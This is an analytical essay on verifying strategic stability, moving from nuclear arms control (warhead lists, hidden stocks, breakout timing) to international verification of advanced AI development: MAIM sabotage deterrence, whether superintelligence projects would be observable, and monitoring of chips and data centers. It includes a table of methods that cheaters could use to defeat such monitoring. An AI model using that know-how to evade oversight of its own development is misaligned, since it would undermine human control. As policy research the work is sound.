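Even if inspectors solved all these problems and found every hidden warhead, they would show only that both states were keeping to their limits. A treaty might allow two rivals 1,000 warheads each. If each rival has 100 missiles in silos, with ten warheads on each missile, either can aim two warheads at every enemy silo by firing only 20 missiles. If each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its target, about one enemy missile survives, and the attacker has 80 left. But if each rival has 1,000 missiles with one warhead apiece, an attacker that fires them all destroys about 900 and has none left, while its enemy still has about 100. Inspectors would report full compliance in both cases, although only the missiles with ten warheads give each side a strong reason to strike first.

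Assessing stability requires a model of what would happen if two forces fought, as well as the weapons count needed to check compliance with an agreed limit. The US Senate asked for something like this when it approved START in 1992 and required the president to compare the military significance of Soviet violations of arms treaties with that of Soviet compliance. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, complains that the resulting report gave four pages to violations of the INF Treaty and a fifth of a page to the overall comparison. He had worked on the Senate committee's staff, so he wasn't a neutral critic. The committee's own report had used an "exchange model" to calculate how many weapons would survive an attack, with and without cheating.

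A model also needs a judgment about which weapons are dangerous. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, people who want arms control to promote stability usually regard missiles on submarines as stabilizing and large land-based missiles as destabilizing. Critics reply that weapons don't fit neatly into these two categories, and that a state can't easily tell which kind its rival is deploying.

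To conclude that a situation is stable, each state would have to know what weapons its rival has declared, whether the rival has hidden others, how quickly it could build more, and whether it feels equally safe.

### Declared weapons

*Verifying a Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons* (Fetter and Oelrich, 2010) reviews past agreements and finds that none had put verified limits on nuclear warheads themselves. Under START, inspectors checked that a missile carried no more than its permitted number of warheads, and each side estimated the other's total by multiplying that number by the number of missiles. New START let inspectors count the warheads on a missile, but it didn't limit the ones in storage.

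A full list of warheads and their locations would help an attacker. Fetter and Oelrich describe a way for a state to commit itself to a list without showing it:

1. The state writes an entry for each warhead, including its location.
2. It runs each entry through a formula that produces a short code, or "digest", and hands over the codes. Nobody can work back from a code to the entry.
3. Inspectors pick some of the codes, and the state gives them the matching entries.
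4. The inspectors confirm that those entries produce the same codes, and then visit the sites.

Fetter and Oelrich think that 20 or 30 correct entries would give high confidence in the whole list, but this is true only if any falsification is on a large scale. Thirty random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false entry if 10% of the entries are false, but only a 26% chance if 1% are. Checking the list also cannot reveal a warhead that its owner left off.

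### Hidden weapons

Inspectors can look for missing warheads by estimating how much bomb material a country has ever produced and comparing the estimate with what it has declared. Fetter (1996), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, explains that every 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium yields about 5 kilograms of weapons-grade material and 995 kilograms of depleted uranium, so inspectors can compare what went into a plant with what came out. He thinks they are unlikely to reduce the uncertainty below 5% or 10%, because records may be careless, incomplete or false. For example, he suggests that Soviet plant managers may have understated their output in good years to guard against missing later quotas.

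The larger a country's stock of fissile material, the more bombs a given percentage error represents. Fetter cited an estimate that Russia had enough material in the mid-1990s for about 100,000 bombs, so a 5% error would amount to 5,000. The same percentage error would amount to 150 bombs for France and one for Pakistan. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates a much smaller uncertainty for the United States and Russia, several hundred bombs' worth each after thorough verification, but still thinks either could hide at least several dozen bombs.

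South Africa's experience shows what inspectors can achieve in favorable conditions. The country built six bombs in the 1980s, dismantled them in secret and announced this in March 1993. It then gave the IAEA a full history of the program, a list of the people involved and access to any relevant site. The enrichment plant's handwritten records matched the amount of enriched uranium that South Africa declared. But comparing the uranium entering and leaving the plant left much more doubt, because the operators had kept poor records of the depleted uranium. Inspectors could have reduced this doubt by testing some 600 cylinders still at the site, but the agency decided that the extra confidence wasn't worth the expense.

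Fetter thinks other countries accepted this result partly because South Africa had little reason to cheat. It faced no nuclear-armed enemy, and its government was more worried about losing control of the bombs during the move to majority rule. Neither the United States nor Russia could reassure the other in this way, and their stockpiles are about a thousand times as large.

Searching for a hidden store directly is harder still. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) examines how large a stock might escape detection. It reports that instruments can detect the radiation from bomb material only within about 100 meters, and that satellites and other remote methods would probably miss a storage site. The surest way to find one is to be told by someone who knows, as inspectors in Iraq learned of hidden programs from Hussein Kamil.

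### What a clean record shows

Fetter expects some doubts to fade if monitoring keeps finding nothing. How quickly they should fade depends on how likely monitoring is to find something that is there. Suppose a state thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a hidden stock, and a 50% chance each year of detecting one if it exists. Out of 1,000 such rivals, 200 would have a hidden stock, and 25 of those would escape detection for three years. The other 800 would have nothing to find, so after three years without a detection, the chance of a hidden stock is 25/825, or about 3%.

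If the chance of detection is only 10% a year, 146 of the 200 escape detection, and the chance of a hidden stock is still 146/946, or about 15%. It takes 20 years without a detection for that chance to fall to 3%. A low detection rate seems more realistic for a small store that few people know about.

The rate itself is also uncertain. The last column of the table shows what a state should believe if it thinks that 50% and 10% are equally likely to be the true rate:

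| Clean years | Detection rate of 50% | Detection rate of 10% | Either rate equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 8% | 4% |

A government that used the average detection rate, 30%, would put the chance that a hidden stock exists after ten clean years at 0.7%, when it should be 4%. The average is misleading because a stock that has escaped detection for ten years is almost certainly hard to detect. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that no method in use could find the stock, the chance that one exists stays above 2.4% however long the record remains clean.

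The INF Treaty shows how such a record can mislead. The Soviet Union destroyed 239 SS-23 missiles under the treaty, but another 72 were in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. According to Hafemeister, the United States learned of them only in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its share. American negotiators hadn't asked about missiles in allied countries, partly because they didn't want to discuss the Pershing missiles that West Germany owned. The United States concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and probably violated the treaty.

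Detection rates can also fall over time. INF inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided, and the United States became aware of a Russian violation only after 2010 (Foreign Service Journal, 2020). A decade without a detected violation is much better evidence of compliance if inspectors were present.

Good verification can leave enough doubt to deter an attack but still too much to reassure a state that has disarmed. In the earlier example with a deterrence threshold of 1%, a 3% chance that the target has hidden weapons is more than enough to prevent an attack. But a state that has given up its own weapons may be unable to tolerate a 3% chance that its rival kept some. In a crisis, the threshold can rise above 3%, and the doubt then no longer deters.

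### How fast a rival could build more

A state that has hidden nothing can still be dangerous if it can build weapons quickly. *Breakout* is a rapid build-up, from permitted or hidden capacity, that a state completes before its rivals can respond. Let D be the time the rivals need to detect the build-up, R the time they need to respond, and B the time the builder needs to reach a dangerous advantage. The rivals can prevent a breakout only if

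D + R < B.

Suppose two states have 1,500 warheads each, and a two-to-one advantage would be dangerous. If one state can add 100 warheads a month, it needs 15 months to reach 3,000. A rival that takes three months to notice and six more to respond has six months to spare. If the first state can add 300 a month, it needs only five months, and the rival's response comes too late.

The condition also limits how long any finding of stability holds. If building takes 15 months, responding takes six, and inspections are the only source of warning, inspectors have to return at least every nine months.

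Whether an advantage is dangerous depends on the kind of forces each side has. If both sides rely on submarines that nobody can find, even a large number of extra warheads may give neither side a reason to strike first. A much smaller advantage could matter if they rely on missiles in silos.

New START dealt with part of this problem. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers, and 800 launchers in total. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the cap on total launchers was meant to prevent breakout. Since the treaty expired, either side has been free to "upload", or mount more warheads on the missiles it already has. Rose Gottemoeller, a former State Department official in charge of verification, warned the Senate that Russia had room on its missiles for many more warheads and surplus capacity to make them. The Cipher Brief's *After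 New START* puts the American stock of stored warheads and bombs at about 1,900, more than the treaty had allowed the United States to deploy.

A state can protect itself by preparing to respond faster, but the same preparations usually let it build faster too. Suppose both states in the first example halve their building and response times. The builder now needs seven and a half months, while its rival needs three to notice and three to respond, so the margin shrinks from six months to one and a half. If they halve the times again, building takes less than four months, but detection and response take four and a half, mainly because detection still takes three.

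Some proposals would replace finished weapons with the ability to rebuild them, an approach Ford calls "countervailing reconstitution". He thinks it could help with some reductions even if it couldn't support complete disarmament. But as Fetter notes, leaving states able to make nuclear weapons makes it harder to verify that they have eliminated all of them and to give warning if they start making them again.

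### Molecular manufacturing as the extreme case

Some early writers on molecular manufacturing considered what would happen if building took almost no time. The technology does not exist, and Umbrello and Baum (2018) note in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* that it may not be feasible, although living cells already assemble proteins from molecular instructions. The early argument is therefore most useful for testing the timing condition under extreme assumptions.

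In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) imagined production systems that could copy themselves in as little as 15 minutes. They would multiply until they ran short of materials or energy, and then make weapons. The whole build-up might take a day. A state one generation behind would be at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage, and each further generation of delay would roughly double that ratio. Gubrud thought that an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike. At the fastest rate he imagined, a state that started half an hour early would gain a four-to-one advantage.

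In an ordinary arms race, a head start matters less as time passes. If two states each make 100 missiles a month and one starts three months early, it is ahead by 600 to 300 after six months, but only by 3,000 to 2,700 after 30. If their production doubles every month, the same head start gives an eight-to-one advantage, which lasts until the leader runs short of resources. GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014) gives the example of a factory that copies itself in a day, which could lead to a billion factories in a month. Slower copying would still be very fast by inspectors' standards.

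Gubrud also warned of "virtual" arsenals, presumably weapons that a state could make at short notice but hadn't yet made. Inspectors could correctly report that both sides had almost no weapons, and the report might be out of date the next day. He expected neither side to leave such a large gap between what it had and what it could cheaply make. Once both had built up, their forces would mix in the oceans and in space, and tiny sensors would find even submarines. As opposing weapons got closer together, attacks would take less time, and striking everywhere at once would give the attacker an advantage. He concluded that hostile states with this technology could not maintain a stable armed peace.

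But Gubrud thought a promise not to produce weapons on a massive scale, or prepare the facilities to do so, was "not an unverifiable commitment", because states could allow monitoring on their territory. He worried that they would withdraw from the arrangement in a crisis. This shows how compliance differs from stability. Monitors could confirm that nobody had started building, but that wouldn't ensure that either side had time to respond if somebody did.

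The uncertainty might still make states careful. In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, Treder (2005), a co-founder of a think tank on the risks of molecular manufacturing, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, thought it would be nearly impossible to know how much military capacity a rival might have in the near future. He wrote that greater uncertainty "could foster caution", but that it could also increase the temptation to attack first to stop the technology from spreading. The same two effects compete in the models of deterrence by doubt. Treder didn't say which would be stronger, but he expected unstable conditions overall because states would have less time to respond to an attack.

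Chris Phoenix, the other founder, told GiveWell that new kinds of attack and defense might appear so quickly that nobody could calculate whether retaliation would still work. He also thought a secret government program might give no warning, because it could hire competent scientists whose absence from the journals nobody would notice.

These writers probably overstate how long a lead would last. If two states have equal resources, the one that starts two hours later also runs out of materials about two hours later, and the gap then closes. The leading state would have to decide, deploy its weapons and win within a few hours. Gubrud accepted that nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until the technology was very refined, and that politicians might not dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal. But he replied that no two states would have exactly equal resources or technology, so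 one might still hope to gain a lasting advantage.

### Whether the other side feels safe

A state that is satisfied about its rival's weapons must also consider what the rival believes, because a frightened rival may attack, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model of reciprocal fear. Inspectors cannot measure how secure a government feels.

Governments may also be divided about what the evidence means. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* distinguishes monitoring, the collection of data, from verification, a political judgment about whether a party is complying. Hafemeister recalls that in 1987 six American agencies split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably broken a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests. They disagreed about how to allow for geological differences between the Soviet and American test sites. President Reagan accused the Soviets of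 a "likely" violation, and the next president withdrew the charge in 1990 after measurements at the Soviet site. To judge how safe American leaders felt, a Soviet official would have had to predict the outcome of that dispute.

Shared evidence can help with this problem in a way that spying can't. If a situation is stable and each side's spies have an independent 90% chance of recognizing it, there is only an 81% chance that both sides feel safe, and neither knows what the other's spies have reported. If inspectors from both sides read the same instrument together, they may both be wrong, but each knows what the other has seen. Each side still has to guess what the other's government will conclude.

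### Catching cheating in time

The claim that stability can't be verified has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, no two armed states could ever verify that their situation is stable. In the weak form, states can't verify this under certain conditions, such as when a small hidden stock would be decisive or when breakout takes less time than detection and response.

If "verify" means removing all doubt, the strong form of the claim is true but not very interesting. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, observed that total certainty is unobtainable, so the useful question is how much cheating would matter militarily. The American standard of "effective verification", as the Congressional Research Service describes it, requires timely detection only of militarily significant violations. Paul Nitze told the Senate at the INF Treaty hearings that the purpose was to "deny the other side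 the benefit" of cheating. Four years later, Secretary of State James Baker said verification should also reveal patterns of minor violations that posed no immediate danger.

Hafemeister judges that none of the six INF Treaty violations listed in the 1993 report was militarily significant. The violations included unannounced movements of training launchers and a ten-day refusal to let Americans scan missiles leaving a factory. Over the same period, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles that could carry 3,154 warheads.

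Fetter and Oelrich extend the standard to a world without nuclear weapons. They argue that a cheater could do little with one or a few bombs. It would need dozens to prevent reprisals and stop others from rearming, and dozens more to allow for losses and malfunctions. It also couldn't threaten anyone without revealing the weapons, and others would then rebuild their own in perhaps six months to two years.

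Fetter and Oelrich's historical evidence is a count of about 50 crises between 1945 and 2005 in which only one side had nuclear weapons. The nuclear state prevailed in three-quarters of them, but it almost always also had overwhelming conventional superiority. They acknowledge that the count leaves out any crisis that nuclear weapons prevented. A world in which only one state had nuclear weapons would also be very different from the one in which those crises took place.

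Fetter and Oelrich regard a hidden force of several dozen to 100 weapons as militarily significant. If the uncertainty about American and Russian material amounts to enough for several hundred bombs, inspectors couldn't at first rule out a force of that size, so it seems the standard would fail there. Fetter and Oelrich expect confidence to grow over time, and they point out that a treaty only has to be less risky than a world without one. Fetter concluded in an earlier study that disarmament will become possible when cheating no longer seems very likely or very important.

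Effective verification therefore refutes the strong form of the claim, because states can sometimes show that anything they have missed wouldn't matter. The weak form still holds, because the standard requires a response in time. The standard also doesn't specify what counts as "militarily significant", and nobody can specify that without first working out what would make the situation unstable.

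### Forces large enough to absorb cheating

As Wohlstetter argued, cheating also matters less when forces are large and well protected. During the Senate's 2010 debate on New START, James Miller, a senior Pentagon official, testified that even large-scale Russian cheating wouldn't affect American submarines at sea or bombers on alert. Manzo (2010) adds in *A Contentious New START* that 50 to 100 extra warheads wouldn't let Russia escape devastating retaliation. Robert Gates, then defense secretary, wrote in a letter reported by Fox News (2015) that if Russia exceeded the limits, the United States could respond by putting its submarines and bombers on higher alert and loading them with more warheads.

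Keith Payne, a nuclear strategist, objected that the ability to retaliate isn't enough, because deterring credibly and reassuring allies also require flexible forces. Senator John McCain asked what the point of a treaty was if cheating had no consequences, and whether it would make no difference if Russia had two or three times as many weapons as the United States. Manzo replies that Miller was describing how well prepared the United States was, not treating violations as unimportant. Seven former commanders of American strategic forces argued that the treaty was still worth having because it would make Russian forces more predictable and so help the United States plan its own.

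If both sides have large forces that can survive an attack, the strong form of the claim fails again, at least for hidden warheads. Each side can examine its own forces and conclude that no plausible amount of cheating would disarm it. But this protection disappears as arsenals shrink. A hidden stock of 100 warheads is about 6% of the New START limit of 1,550, but it would increase an arsenal of 200 by half. So the weak form applies to deep reductions and to small nuclear powers.

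Large forces also don't remove the other sources of doubt. The United States could use its stored warheads to respond to Russian cheating, but it could also use them to break out of the limits itself, and Russia could do the same with its own. A state that knows its submarines could survive an attack with extra warheads may still not know whether its rival has learned to find the submarines.

### Peace before inspections

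The oldest reply is that deterrence worked before there were any inspectors. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) notes that the INF Treaty, signed in 1987, was the first in American history to allow US inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so the two countries avoided nuclear war for 38 years without such inspections.

The calculation for a clean inspection record also applies to a peaceful one. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the chance of getting through 38 years without one would have been 68%. At 2% a year, it would have been 46%. The long peace is therefore good evidence that war wasn't very likely in any given year, but it doesn't distinguish a safe situation from one that would probably have led to war within a century. Gubrud thought the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had come within a few accidents or bad decisions of a nuclear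 war.

For most of that time, from the 1960s on, the two sides could count each other's silos and submarines by satellite. They could also monitor each other under SORT, a 2002 treaty that cut deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 on each side. The Atlantic Council (2026) points out that SORT had no verification provisions, but START's inspections were still in force for most of the decade.

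The Cold War shows that two states can avoid war without verifying that their situation is stable. This counts against the view that unverifiable situations must end in war, but not against either form of the impossibility claim, because both concern what the two states could have known. The superpowers also had years to notice and respond to most changes in each other's forces. A state that relies on their example is assuming that its rival would need as long to build a decisive advantage.

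## Advanced AI as a capability that is hard to verify

Advanced AI might let a state gain a decisive advantage much faster than either Cold War superpower could have. The greatest concern is *superintelligence*, AI that would far surpass humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that built it first might use it to design weapons that nobody else could match.

### Why AI is hard to count

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called *weights*, that a developer produces by running a training program on thousands of specialized chips. A satellite can photograph the building that houses the chips, but the photograph doesn't show what the model can do. The developer may also keep its strongest model private for months or never release it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AI is harder to count than planes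 or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore disagree about which was stronger and go to war, each expecting to win.

Even developers don't fully know what their own models can do, because a model may have abilities that no test has brought out. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) finds no equivalent for detecting the harm an AI system might do. Some researchers try to work out what a model's internal calculations mean, but their methods don't yet give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

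The difficulty of verifying AI capabilities is a problem for the theory of disclosure as well as for inspectors. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a small power knows whether it has weapons and only has to decide whether to prove it, but an AI developer could open everything to inspectors and still be unable to prove that its model was harmless.

Deterrence by doubt also works less well. A state might hold back if it suspected its rival already had an unreleased model that could cripple power grids. But if it suspected the rival was still training a superintelligence, it would have the same reason to attack early as if the rival were still building a nuclear weapon.

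### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

The best-known proposal for AI deterrence relies on that temptation to attack early. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. States would deter each other from trying to dominate the world through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that seemed likely to succeed. The argument runs roughly as follows:

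1. A state that alone had superintelligence could overpower its rivals, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons.
2. Its rivals couldn't trust it not to, so they would treat the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They could see the project coming and sabotage it in time.
4. The leading state would rather slow down than suffer sabotage or fight a war.
5. So no state would make an all-out bid for dominance.

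Premise 1 depends on how large one country's lead could become. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect the danger to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. This could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in ability. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, reply that progress may stay gradual and that a trailing state might steal the leader's model weights.

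Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to dominance. As Rendall and colleagues note, James Fearon has argued that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to disarm a nuclear power. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds that states can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an incomplete attack could leave dozens of warheads intact. The evidence that the largest powers can still hide their submarines supports this objection. But a government may fear losing its deterrent even if the deterrent is safe, so the objection doesn't make premise 2 false.

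MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two in a formal model. In a nuclear standoff, let V be the value of a successful first strike, I the expense of launching it, D the damage from retaliation, and π the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used. Striking pays only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

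With I = 10 and D = 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 9,100 if the chance of disarming the enemy is 10%, but only 122 if it is 90%. Each side can therefore wait safely as long as its weapons would survive. In the model's AI race, the winner dominates the loser completely, so the loser can't retaliate. If the winner loses control of its AI, the loser suffers the resulting disaster too. Under these assumptions, waiting is never safe, and a threat has to take effect before the rival's project is finished.

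### Whether rivals would see enough

Premise 3 has drawn the most criticism. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that the easiest things to watch, such as chips and data centers, may be poor guides to progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials by releasing R1, a model that had taken much less money and equipment to develop than leading American ones. This was partly due to better algorithms, which satellites could not have detected. Arnold also expects progress to come in spurts and to be spread across many laboratories and sites. Because spies who monitor a project may also steal from it, the state under observation has good reason to respond with secrecy and disinformation.

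A state monitoring a rival might sabotage a harmless project, such as a stockpile of chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, or it might miss a dangerous one. Suppose 5% of the rival's large AI projects are bids for dominance, and intelligence agencies flag 80% of these along with 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they would miss 10 of the 50 dangerous ones and flag the other 40 along with 95 harmless ones, so about 70% of the flagged projects would be harmless.

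The state might still attack flagged projects. If a rival's dominance would mean a loss of 100, and sabotage has a 50% chance of preventing it but brings a loss of 10 through retaliation and tension, sabotage is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real threat exceeds 20%. A flagged project, at 30%, is above that threshold. If a quiet cyberattack brings a loss of only 2, the threshold drops to 4%, and the state has reason to interfere even with projects on which it has no intelligence. Mistaken attacks would then be more common, though each would be less serious.

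Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but argue that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, and that MAIM would reduce it through communication, inspections and a "ladder" of gradually harsher sabotage. This is a fair defense of trying to manage the danger, though it doesn't show that rivals would see enough for the threats to work.

The speed of a recursion also matters. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. David Abecassis, whose *Refining MAIM* was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2025, thinks it might take only days or weeks. Rivals that need three months to detect a recursion and respond may be in time if it takes many months, but not if it takes only weeks. If the time is too short, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, states could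 agree on an earlier stage of development as the trigger for sabotage.

Any trigger has to be recognizable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a state could approach superintelligence in steps too small to provoke a response. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the trigger, and argue that vaguer triggers can also deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack.

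That example is weak evidence, since rivals may not have wanted to attack the grid. It also concerns doubt about how the United States would respond to an act both sides could recognize, whereas a developer that gradually hands more of its research to AI may not know when it has crossed the line. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of such a feedback loop have arguably begun, because AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering.

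### Whether sabotage would deter

The threat of sabotage might not deter a state even if rivals could see everything it was doing. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having it sabotaged. Suppose a project costs 5 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded, and rivals have a 90% chance of stopping it. The 10% chance of success is worth 10, so going ahead still gains the state 5 on average. If the sabotage also destroyed data centers worth 10, the 90% risk of losing them would subtract another 9. The state would then expect to lose 4 and would do better not to go ahead.

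Sabotaging a training run does little damage beyond the project itself, while bombing data centers does much more but may start a war. The mildest threats are therefore the most believable but also the least likely to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a determined rival, because the rival would have to divert resources from research to protection and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate.

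The leading state could make threats of its own. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They describe an alternative in which the United States promises massive retaliation for sabotage, protects its data centers and deliberately makes its progress hard to judge. This would be a form of deterrence by doubt, with the usual weakness that rivals who can't tell how close a project is to completion may attack early.

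MAIM works best if projects stay vulnerable. Delaney suggests that its supporters should build data centers in remote places and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and interfere without missiles. But weak security also makes a dangerous model easier to steal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that with strong security, MAIM could depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

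Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he estimates a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months and, if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are one analyst's judgments, and the result is sensitive to them. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten points gives 15%.

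In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. The aftermath makes the comparison less encouraging, because the bombing left inspectors unable to establish where Iran's enriched uranium was, and another war began eight months later. Sabotaging an AI project could likewise leave rivals unsure whether copies of the weights had survived.

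### Uncertainty about who would win

MAIM treats poor visibility as a problem to reduce, but Eric Drexler, the engineer who developed the idea of molecular manufacturing, sees some uncertainty as useful. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he argues that no state can be justifiably confident of winning. Experts disagree about what current systems can do, new methods keep proving forecasts based on computing power wrong, and weapons often perform unexpectedly in war. States also don't know what their rivals know. In 2023, for example, investigators discovered that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation, had been inside the networks of critical American infrastructure for years.

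Suppose winning an AI race is worth 10 to a state, losing it −90, and a stable agreement 0. Racing is then better than the agreement only if the state has more than a 90% chance of winning. Drexler argues that no state can honestly claim such odds today. The situation becomes dangerous if one side gains that confidence, or if its rival merely believes it has. A state that expects to lose might take extreme measures, such as exploding a nuclear weapon high above its rival so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys data centers without directly harming people.

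Uncertainty encourages restraint in this example only if the rival is also holding back. If the rival is racing, a state that stays out is sure to lose, so even a 10% chance of winning is a reason to race. Governments may also respond to uncertainty with optimism, each believing it has the better scientists. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies a more reliable benefit of uncertainty, which is that it reduces the temptation to attack. The paper argues that a race to superintelligence carries a serious risk of war unless rivals are unaware of how important superintelligence is, can't see the project, or believe they might win. But doubt about who is ahead may also keep both sides racing.

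Verification could itself cause the crisis Drexler fears if an inspection revealed that one side was a year ahead. He proposes letting states verify particular limits while keeping other details secret, so that they can remove dangerous uncertainties without losing the useful ones. It isn't clear that they could separate the two neatly, because data proving that a state has kept to a limit on computing power would also help its rivals estimate how far ahead it is.

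### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to be among the hardest technologies to control, because its military and civilian uses look alike and it is spreading through the whole economy. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but not for superintelligence. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would need the largest data centers, which satellites can easily see, and that the economy wouldn't depend on the project until it succeeded. States could also keep training computers apart from those that run military AI, so that inspectors would learn few military secrets.

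They also think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. In their illustrative payoffs, each of two states gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state does better to hold back if it is more than 11% sure that its rival will too. But this threshold depends on how much a government values winning. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the state would need to be more than 50% sure, and if racing alone were worth more than 10, no degree of certainty would be enough.

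Another of their examples requires stricter verification. Suppose the United States thinks that it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers these outcomes equally disastrous, it will build unless verification brings the chance of China building one below 10%. If it were 99% confident of keeping control, verification would have to bring that chance below 1%.

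There is less reason to think such a project would stand out than to think rivals could see it. Companies build the largest data centers partly to sell AI services, and the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Work on superintelligence might therefore look like ordinary business. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would be even harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power they need.

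### A warning system instead of a limit

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a more modest agreement, which would let development continue but require the United States and China to declare in advance any training run that uses more than an agreed amount of computation. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A jointly run office would compare these records with chip inventories and could ask for access to a site if something didn't match.

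Such a deal makes sense only if both sides expect to keep developing AI and neither thinks a small lead would become permanent. Each must also prefer being warned to catching up in an emergency. If the leader thinks it can gain a lasting monopoly, it has no reason to join, because warning its rival would weaken that advantage. The proposal is least likely to succeed in this situation, which is the one MAIM's supporters fear most.

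Daley shares Vaynman's worry that AI will worsen the transparency-security trade-off. Better monitoring tools could make agreement harder. Records of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the records for better software to analyze later. The inspected state would respond by releasing less. Its rival would then be less certain that it was complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections.

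Such disputes have a precedent. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number followed from the science of telling explosions from earthquakes. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which would have required inspections.

To slow this cycle, Daley proposes designing instruments that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side check what the instruments have collected. He thinks no one has yet shown that this could work against a determined state. Inspectors' reports would also come too late to serve as a warning if they discovered a training run only after the developer had trained and copied the model.

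### Monitoring chips and data centers

The most detailed plans for verification concentrate on computing hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that each side's declared work is what it says it is and obeys the rules. They also have to establish that there is no undeclared work, either at known data centers or at hidden ones. Baker and colleagues describe six methods, each of which has different weaknesses:

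| Method | How it would work | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips record what they run | Untrusted suppliers or tampering |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, and analysts compare it with the declared work | Work disguised to look like the declared work |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate total computing and rerun samples of declared work on trusted computers | Code and data designed to fool the samples |
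| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | A small, loyal team |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | People who lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted signals reveal violations | Secrecy, and evidence that others can't check |

States could soon start using the methods that rely on people. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually make the technical methods work too, but that cheaters could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

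Combining methods helps a great deal if they fail for different reasons. If each of the six had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 98% of the time. But inspectors can't use taps and meters to monitor a data center they don't know about. If only informants, interviews and spies could reveal a hidden site, and each had an independent 20% chance of doing so, at least one would reveal it 49% of the time.

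Some verification measures use familiar equipment. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), suggest that both sides jointly monitor the entrances of data centers, much as inspectors watched missile factories under START. They judge that this would be feasible in less than two years. Cameras inside would show whether anybody removed or added chips. Some other checks would be difficult in a data center that mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary ones.

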